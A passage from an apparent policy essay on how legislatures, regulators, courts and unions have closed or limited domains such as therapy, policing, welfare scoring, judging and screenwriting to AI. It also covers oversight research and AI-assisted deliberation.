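Some convictions do last. In the moralisation study, researchers gave participants a task that AI could help with 75 and 573 days later. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used the AI 42% less. A legislature could therefore expect a core of people to remain opposed, but it could be much less sure about everyone else. That is a good reason to put a review date on any limit that rests mainly on public opinion.

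None of these surveys tested whether oversight would make AI acceptable. In May, Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment to test this (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They planned to show about 1,500 US adults scenarios such as AI judges and autonomous weapons, some with human oversight and some without, and ask how much better than people the AI would have to be to be acceptable. If oversight lowers that margin for weapons but not for judges, the result would help show where checking can replace a limit on where AI is used.

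### Oversight research as evidence for approval

There is a serious case that oversight research bears on where AI belongs. A legislature considering whether to allow AI into a domain wants to know how often the AI will go wrong and whether anyone would notice. Green's procedure would also require agencies to prove that their oversight works, and oversight research can supply that proof or show that it doesn't exist.

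Developers sometimes present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the work can tolerate some errors.

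How much error is acceptable depends on the domain. A company can rerun a failed experiment, but a court can't give someone back three years in prison. The same agent, with the same error rate, could therefore be acceptable in one domain and not in another. On this question, oversight research does help, because it can sort domains by how much error each can tolerate.

Somebody still has to decide how much harm to tolerate. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, the operator sets α, the tolerated rate of harm, but a city council could set it instead. For a system that makes 10,000 benefit decisions a day, lowering α from 5% to 1% would cut the tolerated number of harmful decisions from 500 to 100 a day. Researchers could tell the council how many more cases caseworkers would then have to handle, but not whether harming 100 families a day is acceptable. A councillor who thinks the city shouldn't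 score claimants at all couldn't express that view by voting on α.

### AI-assisted deliberation

AI might also help the public make such choices. Public deliberation can work well and still take too long, as it did when the United States changed how it allocates donated kidneys. In a process that took 20 years, patients, doctors and advocates worked out a new formula that weighs ten factors. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that both doctors and patients praised the formula.

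Tessler and several of the same colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground faster. It works in these steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
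4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the winner or the leading few.
5. People criticise the chosen statement, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

One question took about 15 minutes. In experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements gave the minority view more weight than that, and people would disagree about whether this is a fault.

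An AI system that drafts a group statement from participants' opinions could be valuable for a citizens' assembly on AI, because it could in principle take in opinions from far more people than fit in a room. This is also where scalable oversight could contribute most directly to collective decisions. With 10,000 participants, each could check whether the statement was fair to her own view, but nobody could read the other 9,999 opinions to check that it was fair to everyone, so people would need help overseeing the system's work. Tessler and colleagues themselves worry that a language model's opacity could undermine the legitimacy of the result.

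Even a statement that faithfully reflects residents' views has no force until an institution adopts it. Whoever writes the question also has a great deal of influence, since residents asked to discuss how to score claimants fairly are unlikely to produce a statement against scoring. A system that looks for common ground may also favour compromises, because most people will sign "Score claimants, with safeguards" more readily than a ban, even though the people most affected may want a ban. Using AI to run the discussion also brings AI into another domain, and somebody ought to authorise that first.

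### Social choice and the order of votes

Researchers can use social choice theory to study such procedures before anyone relies on them. Bachmann and colleagues apply it to the whole process of building an AI system, from authorising its use to choosing the training data, labels and goals. They also treat the finished system as a voting rule, because it turns people's preferences into an outcome. Researchers can then test whether it meets standard requirements, such as producing the same outcome when two people's preferences are swapped.

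This connects the two kinds of control better than most work on oversight does, because the same mathematics covers both whether to use AI and how it should behave. But it is a tool for analysis, and Bachmann and colleagues say plainly that they don't propose any institutions. Nor can the theory always identify what a group wants. Suppose three equally large groups of residents rank the options for scoring welfare claims:

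| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Ban scoring | Score, with human checks | Score without checks |
| Group B | Score, with human checks | Score without checks | Ban scoring |
| Group C | Score without checks | Ban scoring | Score, with human checks |

Group C thinks human checks cost money and protect nobody, so it would rather have a ban on scoring than scoring with checks. Two of the three groups prefer a ban to scoring with checks, two prefer scoring with checks to scoring without them, and two prefer scoring without checks to a ban, so every option loses to another by two groups to one.

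The Habermas Machine can combine rankings using the Schulze method, which resolves circles like this by comparing the sizes of the majorities. Here all the majorities are the same size, so the method would produce a tie. If the city instead votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Officials who set the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

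## What legislatures and regulators have closed to AI

Legislatures, city councils and regulators have already tried to keep AI out of some kinds of work. These limits can fail if lawmakers repeal them or if people keep using AI anyway. Evasion is harder to detect than repeal, since a police force that evades a ban has no reason to announce it.

American laws on AI therapy are the best test so far of legal limits on where AI operates. Therapists were among the workers whom respondents in Friis and Riley's survey most wanted to protect from automation, so a ban on AI therapy is fairly easy to pass. It is hard to enforce because anyone with a phone can already confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

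### Therapy in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's legislature passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in 2025, which took effect on 1 August. The state already licensed therapists, and the act extends this power to software. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public, expressly including therapy through AI over the internet. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app company Veisund.

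The act also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but a client must consent in writing before AI is used on a recorded session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states", and a therapist's review doesn't make any of these lawful.

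Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy fall outside the act.

Nevada's law, AB 406, had taken effect a month earlier. It forbids companies from saying or implying that their AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also forbids them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Schools may not use AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and clinicians may use it for administration but not in direct care. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation.

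Neither law clearly applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy and didn't program it specifically for mental health care. Illinois could argue that ChatGPT provides therapy whenever it counsels a depressed user, but the state would have to show that the conversation was therapy and not self-help. In practice, both laws mostly affect companies that build a product for therapy and describe it that way.

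These companies can't earn an exemption in Illinois by proving that their product works, whereas Doctronic can earn lighter checks in Utah that way. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot for four weeks reported about half as many symptoms on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Even a trial that did show this would not allow AI to conduct therapy in Illinois, because the state's act restricts who may conduct it, regardless of how well it goes.

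### Why published counts of the bans differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen counted six states the month before, and *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for therapists, lists a different set of six. The three lists include eight states in total.

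| | Moen | The Professions Cloud | Ruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vermont | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utah | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | No | Yes | Yes |

The lists differ mainly because they count different things. Moen counts laws aimed at AI therapy, so he includes Utah, which permits mental health chatbots. A company there must disclose that its chatbot is not human, and may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. Ruder counts bans and leaves Utah out, but includes Tennessee, whose law only forbids advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional. A company in Tennessee could run the same chatbot if it didn't make that claim.

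Moen also leaves out any law he couldn't read on an official source, which may be why Colorado and Maine are missing. In four of his six states, Vermont, Rhode Island, Nevada and Illinois, a company may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional to conduct it. Four is the most useful count of real closures, and it would rise to six if Colorado's and Maine's laws turned out to be of the same kind.

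Rhode Island's law, in force since 22 June 2026, copies the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word. Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, and clinicians may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans. Vermont passed its own version the same month.

Which state first banned AI in therapy depends on the definition used. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) calls Illinois the first, although Nevada's law was already in force.

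Other health laws only require a clinician's review, so lists of bans should leave them out. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates. California lets health insurers use AI to process claims, but since January 2025 only a doctor or other qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. In both states, AI can do as much of the preparatory work as before, and patients depend on how carefully the clinician checks it.

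### California's SB 903

California, the largest state, came close to joining the list. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903, introduced in January 2026, would have barred companies from offering or advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, meaning one designed for ongoing personal conversation. Licensed professionals could still have used AI for administration and limited support, but the AI could not have dealt with clients independently, detected their emotions or produced treatment plans without a professional's review, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Padilla's office.

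The bill's sponsors were associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Friedman would have pointed out that chatbots compete with these people. Padilla himself said, according to So, that the bill would keep AI from replacing licensed professionals as well as protect consumers. But the sponsors could also cite evidence of danger, including a series of lawsuits claiming that chatbots had worsened users' mental health and in some cases led to suicide.

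SB 903 would have stopped chatbots from offering therapy at all, but the union's policy director, Ben Eichert, described it as establishing "meaningful human oversight", the phrase other laws use for checking decisions. Someone who heard only that phrase might have thought the bill let chatbots treat patients under supervision.

Opponents focused on access to care. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster, when every county was short of behavioural health workers. Padilla's office acknowledged the shortage, reporting that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but welcomed changes that protected research on AI tools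 for mental health.

The bill's means of enforcement changed as it moved through the legislature. *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from the senator's office, announced civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By July, the state's licensing boards were responsible for enforcement, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A board's strongest sanction is to take away a licence, which a chatbot company doesn't have, although boards can also pursue people who practise without one. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) noted that the cost would have depended on how many complaints the boards received. Enforcement that relies on complaints is weak in this field, because someone who likes her chatbot has no reason to complain about it.

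LegiScan's *CA SB903* records that the Assembly passed the final version 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. The two-year session ended on 30 November, so supporters will need a new bill.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). He also signed limits on AI in patient care, and in all approved seven of the nine AI bills that unions had asked for, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). California thus requires a person to take part in a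 dismissal but has not reserved therapy for people. In 2025 Newsom had also vetoed a bill restricting children's access to chatbots because he feared that it might lead to "a total ban" on their use by minors, Newsday (2025) reported.

The veto left one narrower rule in place. AB 489, a California law that took effect in January 2026, forbids AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Consumer groups had campaigned for it, and the Consumer Federation of America's *AB489 Coalition Letter* (2025) refers to complaints they had filed with state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission about "therapy bots" that implied users were talking to licensed people in confidence. Like Tennessee's law, AB 489 restricts what a company may claim about its chatbot but still lets the chatbot counsel people.

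### What people did after the bans

There is little public evidence of fines under the Illinois or Nevada laws, so the best evidence of compliance comes from the companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. People in Illinois who tried to download Ash, an AI therapy app, saw a message asking them to write to their legislators. Its maker complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but left alone the general chatbots that lawmakers had worried about.

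Another company, Earkick, had begun to call its chatbot a therapist after users did so in their reviews. It then dropped the term and described the product as a chatbot for self-care. The chatbot remained available in Illinois. A rule about what a company offers gives the company a strong incentive to rename its product, and a regulator then has to prove from private conversations that the renamed product is still therapy.

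General chatbots were already far more popular for mental health advice than specialist apps were likely to become. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, or about 5.4 million people nationally. Two-thirds of those users asked at least monthly, and 93% found the advice helpful, although people can also find bad advice helpful.

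In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is around 1.2 million people. State therapy laws barely cover these conversations, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The survey predates all the bans and OpenAI's figure is global, so neither shows that the bans failed. A better test would compare how people in Illinois and a neighbouring state used chatbots before and after August 2025. Without that comparison, the evidence shows only that the bans removed some specialist products and left people with a free and familiar substitute. If specialist products are safer than ChatGPT, as Ash's maker would argue, the laws may have made some users worse off.

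### Teaching in Illinois community colleges

In August 2025 Illinois also closed part of teaching to AI with HB 1859, which applies to the state's community colleges. A qualified person must teach each course, and a college may not replace that person with AI as the sole source of instruction. Teachers may still use AI to support their courses. The legislature only had to amend the statute under which the colleges operate.

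This closure is narrow but comparatively easy to enforce. A college has to name and pay an instructor for each course, so an auditor can use the college's records to find a course that lacks one. Students would also notice. The law applies only to the college, so a student can still use an AI tutor at home.

The words "sole source" leave a gap, because a college could make one instructor responsible for ten courses in which AI delivers the lessons and marks the essays, and still argue that it had complied. The law does more to ensure that a course has a teacher than to protect how much she teaches. Few community colleges were trying to run courses without teachers in 2025, so it is too early to credit the law with stopping them.

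### Companion chatbots and children

Most of the recent chatbot laws set conditions on AI in a domain rather than closing the domain to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws share several themes, including telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and responding to crises. A company that complies may still offer AI companionship to anyone the law allows.

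New York went further in October 2026, restricting how companion chatbots may behave with children. The law prohibits certain chatbot features, so a company can keep its young users by removing those features, although the headline of Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) could suggest that the state had banned AI companions for minors. The law threatens companies less than such a ban would, and it is perhaps easier to apply, because a regulator can open an account as a child and see how the chatbot behaves.

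California combined similar rules with more ways to enforce them. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, may also sue. Another bill he signed that month limits the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The right to sue matters because a parent may find a private conversation on a child's phone that a state agency may not see.

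Companies also influence which products these laws cover. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their main products. A rule for "companion" chatbots is open to this because the same general-purpose model can be a companion to one user and a homework helper to another. If the definition depends on the maker's intent, it may not cover the most widely used chatbots.

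### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the broadest list of prohibited AI uses. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it as Article 5 of the AI Act, and it applies to public bodies and private companies in all 27 countries. The original eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025.

| Prohibited practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
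| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original data |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
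| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | No exceptions |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Police may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement | Allowed for some searches, imminent threats and serious crimes |

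Most of these prohibitions cover a practice rather than a whole domain. In the EU, an employer may use AI to screen applicants or schedule shifts, but not to infer from a worker's face that she is angry. Lawmakers banned this partly because they doubted that AI could read emotions reliably across cultures and individuals. They also cited the unequal power of employers and workers, which better software would not change. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions, whereas the EU exempts medical uses from its ban.

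The Act's rule on real-time identification comes closest to closing a domain by default and letting a legislature open it. Police may not scan faces in public unless their country has passed a law allowing it, and then only for the purposes the Act lists: searching for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of serious offences such as murder. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

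The ban applies only to identification in real time. Police who record a crowd and match the faces later fall under the Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply yet and will allow the practice under certain conditions. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Digital rights groups argued that this broke Article 5 because attending a banned march is far too minor an offence to qualify for an exception. But that argument works only if the police identify people in real time, so a force that waits a day for a match may avoid the ban.

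EU lawmakers have since added to the list. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 also prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The change followed a scandal in January, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images of women. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing, so additions don't have to wait for a general revision of the law.

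Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines took effect in August 2025, but several countries were late in naming the authorities that would impose them. There has been little visible enforcement, so it is hard to tell whether companies have dropped the prohibited practices or only become more discreet.

Earlier cases against Clearview AI show how hard it can be to enforce such rules against a foreign company. Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and did not accept that the law applied to it. The Dutch authority complained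 that the earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct, and began to consider holding its directors personally liable. Article 5 of the EU AI Act now prohibits this kind of scraping, but that alone does not make a company without European offices or assets pay its fines.

### Facial recognition in American cities

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own police from using facial recognition when its elected council, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 1 for the measure in May 2019. The board has power over city departments, so the ban covers the police and other departments but not private businesses, residents or federal officers at the airport. The board looked beyond accuracy and found that the technology's danger to civil rights substantially outweighed its claimed benefits, and that constant monitoring threatened people's freedom.

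The board first amended the ban within months, because the ban had accidentally made it unlawful for city staff to use phones that unlock by recognising a face. The amendment allowed these phones and left the rest of the ban in place.

A larger gap arose because the board can't stop another city's police from running a search. Douglas MacMillan reported in the Washington Post in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, police had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. These numbers are small for two large cities over several years and suggest the bans greatly reduced use without ending it, although they include only requests that left a written record.

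The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in December 2020, then relaxed the ban in July 2022 as murders rose. Police investigating violent crimes could now send an image to a state intelligence centre for a search, on condition that trained examiners there checked any match. Police also had to report their searches to the council.

Police then got round these conditions too. MacMillan and a colleague reported in May 2025 that officers had relied for two years on a private network of more than 200 cameras run by a non-profit group, Project NOLA. Its software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent an alert to officers' phones when it found a match. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences, and the police did not report this use to the council, although the rules required it. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the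 alerts in April while her department reviewed whether they were lawful. Within weeks the council was considering an ordinance that would allow live facial recognition.

The council wrote its rules for searches that police request, but Project NOLA owned its cameras and sent police the alerts without being asked. Officials who may not buy a tool can often still receive results from someone who owns it. A stronger rule would forbid police to act on facial recognition results from any source and let courts exclude evidence obtained from those results.

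Some other closures ended by law. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, but a year later a new law replaced the ban and allowed use under conditions. California banned the technology in police body cameras for three years from January 2020, and lawmakers let the ban expire. When a ban has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a second vote to keep it, whereas an expiry date on a pilot forces officials to justify continuing. San Francisco's ban has no expiry date and is still in force after seven years.

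### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used an urgent power under the GDPR, without a vote by any legislature. The Garante found no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about them, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

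The order applied to one system, so it was closer to withdrawing system approval than to closing a domain. Italians could still use other chatbots for anything they had done with ChatGPT. In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI would have to make, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on 28 April, four weeks after it closed.

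In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, which suggests that many programmers got round the block within days. These programmers had unusual technical skill, so the block probably lasted longer for everyone else.

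The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for the original breaches, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The suspension had more effect, because OpenAI had to make changes to get its Italian users back.

### Why some closures hold

Bans on AI have held best where the body that imposed them controls the institution they bind. Illinois can inspect a community college's timetable and cut its funding. It has much less power over a chatbot company in another state, and almost none over a resident who uses ChatGPT at home. City councils fall in between, since they control their own police but not the neighbouring forces and private groups that can give those police the same results.

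Enforcement also depends on whether the person harmed by a breach is likely to find out about it. A student knows whether her course has a teacher, but a suspect may never learn that facial recognition led the police to him, because officers can describe the match in their reports as an ordinary identification. Limits on AI therapy are even harder to enforce, because the person using the chatbot usually wants to use it.

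Companies that want to stay in a market have good reason to obey. OpenAI cooperated with the Garante because it hoped to return to Italy, while Clearview had little business in Europe to lose. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek answered the Garante's questions about its chatbot by denying that European law applied to it. The Garante ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its removal depended on Apple and Google and did not delete copies people had already downloaded.

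The reasons for a closure affect how it ends. Italy suspended ChatGPT over faults that OpenAI could correct, so lifting the suspension after four weeks was a success by the Garante's own standard. New Orleans presented its ban as a protection of civil rights. The council relaxed it after crime rose and councillors decided that the protection required giving up too much, not because the technology had improved. Voters' other priorities can therefore outweigh a principled objection to AI even when no improvement in the technology would answer it.

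These comparisons rest on few cases, and most of the laws are new. The therapy bans are less than two years old, and the federal government could still pre-empt them. The closures that look most secure have also faced the least pressure so far. Illinois's teaching law, for example, would face much more pressure than it has yet if a community college had a shrinking budget and access to a very good AI tutor.

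## What courts, unions and professions have closed to AI

Illinois amended a statute to guarantee its community college students a human teacher. A faculty union might have won much the same rule in a contract, without legislation. Courts can also keep AI out of some kinds of work by setting aside the law that a system depends on, and scientific conferences can do so by rejecting the papers of reviewers who break their rules.

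Few of these bodies answer to the public, so Friedman's suspicion that occupations protect themselves applies to them too. Their defenders reply that these bodies know the work and have to live with the consequences. The strength of that defense depends on who gains from a limit and who loses.

### The Dutch court and SyRI

In 2014 the Dutch government introduced System Risk Indication (SyRI), a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. SyRI combined personal data from several agencies, including data on work, housing and debts, and flagged people who fitted a risk profile. Officials could then investigate them.

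Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. The organisations listed in the Hague District Court's judgment are a lawyers' committee for human rights, two privacy groups, an association of independent therapy practices and a national council that represents benefit recipients. The country's largest trade union federation joined the case. The claimants objected that the government used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Govt. use of AI to identify potential welfare fraud violates human rights* (2020).

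Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the country's constitution, but they may set it aside if it conflicts with treaty provisions that bind everyone. On 5 February 2020 the court used this power against the SyRI legislation, ruling that it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Article 8 allows a state to intrude on private life for a good enough reason, so the court weighed the intrusion against the government's interest in fighting fraud. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) reports that the court found the government's interests too weak to justify the intrusion.

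The court accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud. Its main objection was that the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. Officials looked into each flag before anyone lost a benefit, but the court still ruled against the system because it considered a risk report an intrusion in itself.

The government had to stop using SyRI immediately. It did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, said this was "one of the first times a court anywhere" had stopped such a welfare system (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

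The ruling ended one scheme but did not close welfare to risk scoring. Amsterdam went on designing its Smart Check model and was much more open about how it worked. In 2024 parliament passed a law, which critics called "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data to fight fraud and organised crime.

The judges in the SyRI case had no work of their own to protect. A fairer objection is that unelected judges overruled parliament, but parliament had accepted the European Convention on Human Rights and remained free to legislate again. Courts are also slow, because they can act only when somebody sues. SyRI's legal basis had stood for about six years before a court struck it down.

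### Limits that courts set for judges

Senior courts can also restrict how judges use AI, because they supervise lower courts. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a policy for all Chinese courts, bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the ruling.

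The same policy opens nearly all other court work to AI. Cao (2022), in *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025*, reported that courts had about two years to build a system offering "all-round AI support". Shenzhen introduced AI-assisted trials in 2023. Its system helps with case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported that the system cut the time for preparing a document from an hour to under five minutes.

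A Shenzhen judge may therefore receive an AI-generated summary of the evidence and draft judgment, and still count as the person who decided the case. The limit ensures that a person is answerable for every ruling, but it relies on that person to resist automation bias.

In July 2025 the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala issued India's first policy on the use of AI in courts, which covers the state's district court judges and the staff who assist them. Storyboard18's *No AI verdicts* reports that they may "under no circumstances" use AI to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that they may use it to assist with other work and that those who break the rules face penalties.

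Kerala was responding to judges who had already begun to use chatbots. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) mentions a well-known case in which another Indian court, the Punjab and Haryana High Court, consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether to grant bail. The Kerala policy would forbid a district judge to rely on such an answer, but the court's records would not show that a judge had asked a chatbot at home.

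China's top court returned to the subject in March 2026. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports the argument that judging involves value judgements, which should stay with judges. Li Bin, a partner in a Beijing law firm, warned judges against relying on AI summaries instead of reviewing the details themselves. The red line seems to restate the 2022 limit more than extend it, although AI had improved greatly in between.

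Judges who reserve judging for themselves protect their own office, but they also give up AI help that could spare them a great deal of work. Rules that keep drafting slow also make litigants wait longer, and India's courts already have more than 50 million pending cases. Judges know the work better than anyone, but other people bear most of the consequences of a bad or late judgment.

### What the screenwriters won

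A union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work together. American labour law also requires employers to bargain with it over pay and conditions, and a court or arbitrator can enforce the resulting contract. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023).

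The guild had asked for writing to be almost entirely closed to AI. The law firm McGuireWoods lists the guild's demands: AI "can't write or rewrite literary material" or serve as source material, and nobody may train AI on members' work. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less.

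The contract deals with that fear by changing what studios must pay. Under Article 72 (WGA, 2023), AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer", so nothing it produces counts as literary material. If a studio hires a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay, the studio must tell her where the draft came from and pay her at least the minimum for an original screenplay, with the supplement due when a writer starts from nothing. If a second writer then revises her version, he gets the ordinary rate for a rewrite. The AI draft is disregarded when writing credit is decided.

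The Hollywood writers' guild contract does not ban studios from using generative AI to write or modify scripts, although the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported that the guild had persuaded Hollywood not to do so. The contract expressly describes a studio giving a writer an AI screenplay and sets the writer's pay for that work. Its one real prohibition is that a company "may not require" a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write. A writer who wants to use one needs the company's consent, so either side can refuse.

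Other clauses may do more to keep people employed. The guild's contract sets minimum numbers of writers for many television series, and because AI is not a "writer", it can't fill those posts.

The guild did not win its demand on AI training. The contract left studios free to train AI on scripts they own, but reserved the writers' right to argue in court that the law forbids it. In a December 2024 letter, the guild asked the heads of seven entertainment companies to stop what it called AI companies' theft of writers' work. It has since supported copyright holders in lawsuits over AI training, most recently in October 2026, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

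The guild's next contract, which members ratified in April 2026 without a strike, runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and adds one about AI training. A company that sells an outside developer a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts must notify the guild in writing. The guild may then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The new term doesn't give writers a right to be paid or to refuse, and it doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model.

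John Rogers, a Writers Guild board member, defended the 2023 terms on principle. "AI generated work is not creative work," he told LAist in *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry*. The contract mostly protects writers' income, but it burdens the public very little. Studios can still release films that AI wrote, and so can film-makers who never signed the contract.

### Synthetic actors

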